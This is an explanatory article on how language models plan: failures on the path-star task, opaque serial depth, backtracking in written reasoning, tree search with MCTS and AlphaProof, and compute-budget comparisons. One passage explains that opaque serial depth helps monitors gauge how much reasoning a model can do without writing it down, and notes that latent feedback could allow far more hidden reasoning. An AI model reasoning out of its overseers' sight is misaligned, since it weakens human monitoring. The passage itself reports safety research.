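Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random. They solved about half the graphs with two arms and a fifth of those with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, even when it didn't lead to the goal.

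Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the shortcut removes most of what the model could have learned from the later steps. The model then has to learn the first step from that step alone, which means discovering a sequence of operations that gives the right answer only if every operation is correct. With ten candidates for each of five operations, only one combination in 100,000 would improve its predictions. Networks trained on Nim had a similar difficulty.

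### Training methods that solve it

Bachmann and Nagarajan found that even small models learned the task when the models wrote the path backwards, from the goal to the hub. Hiding the earlier steps of the answer, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone, worked in 5 of 15 settings.

The layout of the input also matters. Frydenlund kept each arm's connections in order and put the question before the graph. An ordinary model with standard training then learned the task in all 11 runs at every size from two to five arms. It failed every time when the connections were shuffled. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) presents several training changes that let ordinary language models solve the task. Frydenlund argues that the task is hard partly because it is so small that it has no easier parts to learn first.

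In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. This training objective resembles the consistency loss that helped EfficientZero learn Atari games quickly. After training on 200,000 examples, the model solved nearly all graphs of three shapes. The largest shape had seven arms of six nodes each around the hub, a size at which an earlier method, from *The Belief State Transformer* (2024), began to fail.

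Diffusion language models can fill in the parts of an answer in any order. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) found that these models filled in the path from the goal back to the hub. Ordinary models could also learn the task, but the number of examples they needed grew much faster with the size of the graph. The two types needed similar numbers of examples when both wrote the path backwards or both predicted only the first step. The advantage of diffusion here therefore comes from the order in which it fills in the path.

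The path-star task shows that standard training can fail to teach lookahead, but it doesn't show that models trained on next tokens can't plan. The task also requires very little search, since there is only one path back from the goal. A model that could make notes before answering could trace that path in its notes and then write it out in forward order.

### How writing adds steps

A transformer can send information from its last layers back to its first only by writing a token. Writing out its reasoning therefore adds the serial steps that Liu and colleagues argue a single pass lacks.

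*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much serial computation a model can do between written tokens. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through something a person can interpret, such as a token. Each operation combines at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two steps. Circuits of different depths may compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size.

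Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large network, so the researchers calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound for a text of T tokens is

11,322 + 20 × log<sub>2</sub> T

One pass through the network allows a chain of up to 11,662 steps at the model's maximum text length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, but the model starts another pass for every token it writes. A thousand tokens of reasoning therefore allow a chain of up to about 11 million steps. Most of these are small arithmetic operations, so the figure doesn't measure how many moves ahead a model can think.

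Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed the measure because people who monitor AI systems want to know how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. A model that fed its internal states back into itself without turning them into tokens could do far more of this unwritten reasoning.

### Trying a line and going back

A written answer can also include false starts. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player might have to make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50. One solution is 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30, and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. When Teoh and colleagues had models write the solution directly, a standard transformer solved 33% of such puzzles. Most of the arithmetic errors were in the last equation, where a model that had started badly made a false calculation to reach the target. A model that could reason in writing first could abandon a bad start and try another.

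A language model that backtracks as it writes out its reasoning is doing a kind of depth-first search, which follows one line until it fails and then returns to an earlier choice. The text serves as the memory, and the model determines when to give up on a line. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) describes small models trained on 200,000 worked examples to find shortest paths in graphs. Those trained on meandering solutions with backtracking handled new graphs better than those trained on efficient solutions.

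Text that looks like a search may still have little effect on the choice of move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They converted 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models into trees of the moves considered. The deepest line averaged between 1 and 3.5 plies, depending on the model. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking deeper made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for the number of first moves considered.

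Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move from its tree, using a simple evaluation function. For every model they analysed, they got better predictions by scoring the positions one ply ahead than by applying minimax to the whole tree. When only one method predicted the move correctly, it was the one-ply method 1,236 times and minimax 512 times.

Part of this difference may come from gaps in the trees, since minimax can give poor values when a tree leaves out the best reply. But when the researchers deleted passages from the reasoning, they found that the choice of move depended mostly on passages about shallow lines. More reasoning still helped overall, and GPT-OSS-120B considered more positions and won more games at a higher effort setting.

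### When an outside program keeps the tree

When the search runs outside the model, a program stores every partial answer, can return to any of them, and uses a fixed rule to choose which to extend. The model only proposes continuations and perhaps scores them. Whether this works well seems to depend on whether partial work can be checked reliably, the number of next steps is manageable, and the program can easily return to earlier states.

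In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on games in text form, using Stockfish's evaluations as the labels for chess. The model can list the legal moves with their values and write out the position that follows a move. Monte Carlo tree search could therefore use it in place of both a chess program's rules and its evaluation function.

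Without search, the model's estimated chess rating was 2923. It rose to 2988 with 100 simulations per move and 3209 with 2,000. Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings of the searching versions are inaccurate, because the scale comes from blitz games and these versions are too slow to play blitz. Search helped more in Connect Four, adding at least 244 points.

The model also learned to write a small minimax tree in a single response. In tests with trees up to four moves wide and two levels deep, its play improved as the tree grew. In one position it first preferred the wrong move, then found the only winning one after writing out the replies. This suggests a model can learn to use written lookahead if it trains on correct examples. But this model trained only on games and can't hold a conversation, so its rating doesn't indicate how well general language models play chess.

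DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search on general reasoning and reported in its 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* that the attempt was unsuccessful. Its researchers had the model divide its reasoning into steps, and a value model scored the partial solutions. Text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, so they limited how many the search could try from each point, which could leave it stuck on a poor line. They also found it hard to train a value model that judged individual steps accurately, and this kept expert iteration from working. They thought search could still improve answers when a value model was already available.

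DeepSeek's successful training method didn't use tree search. It used a program to check the model's complete answers and rewarded the correct ones, and the model learned to write longer reasoning and reconsider its earlier steps. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% for the version trained only this way. The paper gives no scores for DeepSeek's tree search, so we can't tell how far behind it was.

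Formal proofs suit an outside search better. AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The search works as follows:

1. The network proposes several next steps for an unfinished proof.
2. Lean rejects the invalid ones and works out what each valid step leaves to prove.
3. The network estimates how much work remains on each line.
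4. A tree search modelled on AlphaZero's chooses which line to extend.

The program can return to any earlier state of the proof, and when nothing remains to prove, the result is certain. But Lean doesn't show whether a valid step is useful, so the search still relies on the network to estimate that.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, after people had translated them into Lean. It also spent days training on variations of those problems, so search alone doesn't explain the result.

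### Trees and repeated sampling with equal budgets

A tree search usually generates far more text than a single answer, so a fair test gives every method the same budget. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, compared several methods on difficult mathematics problems. Repeated sampling writes many independent answers, while refinement keeps revising one. The researchers' own version of MCTS explores widely at first and concentrates on finishing promising answers as the budget runs out. A separate reward model scored the work. These are the shares of problems solved with 30,000 tokens each:

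| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, well under budget | 22.4% | 49.3% | 73.1% |
| Refinement | 24.1% | 49.0% | 73.9% |
| Repeated sampling | 45.0% | 70.2% | 76.6% |
| Ordinary MCTS | 43.0% | 65.9% | 79.1% |
| Budget-guided MCTS | 44.3% | 71.1% | 80.9% |

Ordinary MCTS did worse than repeated sampling with the two smaller models and better with the largest. The budget-guided version clearly beat sampling with the largest model, but not with the other two. The budget leaves out the reward model's computation. The researchers also turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the table doesn't show whether tree search beats long written reasoning.

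The tree did much better on physics problems, where Miyamoto and colleagues had no reward model for partial solutions. They completed each partial solution five times and scored it by how often the result matched the answer key. With these scores, ordinary MCTS using Qwen3 solved 35.6% of the problems, compared with 24.2% for repeated sampling with majority voting. The answer key wouldn't be available in real use, but the large gain suggests that the quality of the scoring matters a great deal.

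Tree search on a small budget can run out of tokens before it reaches a complete answer. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) found that an MCTS method with 3,000 tokens per problem gave no answer to 74% of one set of mathematics problems. With 10,000 tokens, the figure fell to about 31%.

Many branches also repeat each other. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) reports that most continuations from the same point were nearly identical in meaning. MCTS counts visits to each branch separately, which makes sense in chess, where two legal moves always lead to different positions, but in text several branches may express the same idea in different words. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) proposes learned counts that similar branches share, and reports better results than strong MCTS methods.

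Merging similar branches is a simpler remedy, but it can discard good ideas. Mahila and colleagues tested a method that merges them permanently. It used only about 2,000 tokens even when allowed 10,000. With a small model on school arithmetic, it ran out of branches to explore on nearly every problem.

### Several attempts or one long one

Without tree search, a designer can still spend the compute budget on several independent answers or on one longer attempt, but studies disagree about which works better. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that independent answers do better than answers that build on earlier ones, probably because the latter explore less. But *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that, with equal token budgets, refining earlier answers beat voting among independent ones by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage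 points on a science test.

The task probably explains some of the disagreement. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model had to carry out a long series of dependent steps. Voting among short answers did much worse than written reasoning with the same number of tokens, because more votes can't replace a calculation that must be done in order.

The UK AI Security Institute tested stronger models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). Splitting a fixed budget among several attempts worked best on question-answering tests and worst on tasks such as software repair, where the model changes files as it goes. One long attempt did better on such tasks, possibly because a fresh attempt has to redo the previous one's work.

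They also measured how much a reliable check helps without tree search. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, letting models submit further answers raised the share of questions they eventually got right by 9.3 percentage points. When a program told them whether each answer was correct, the gain was 25.2 points. On three of the other four tests, this feedback made no statistically clear difference.

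We can't tell from these comparisons how the strongest commercial systems work. Chen and colleagues excluded proprietary models from their analysis because the companies provide only summaries of the models' reasoning. If a company hasn't disclosed whether a program outside the model also runs a search, the system's success is not evidence for or against tree search.
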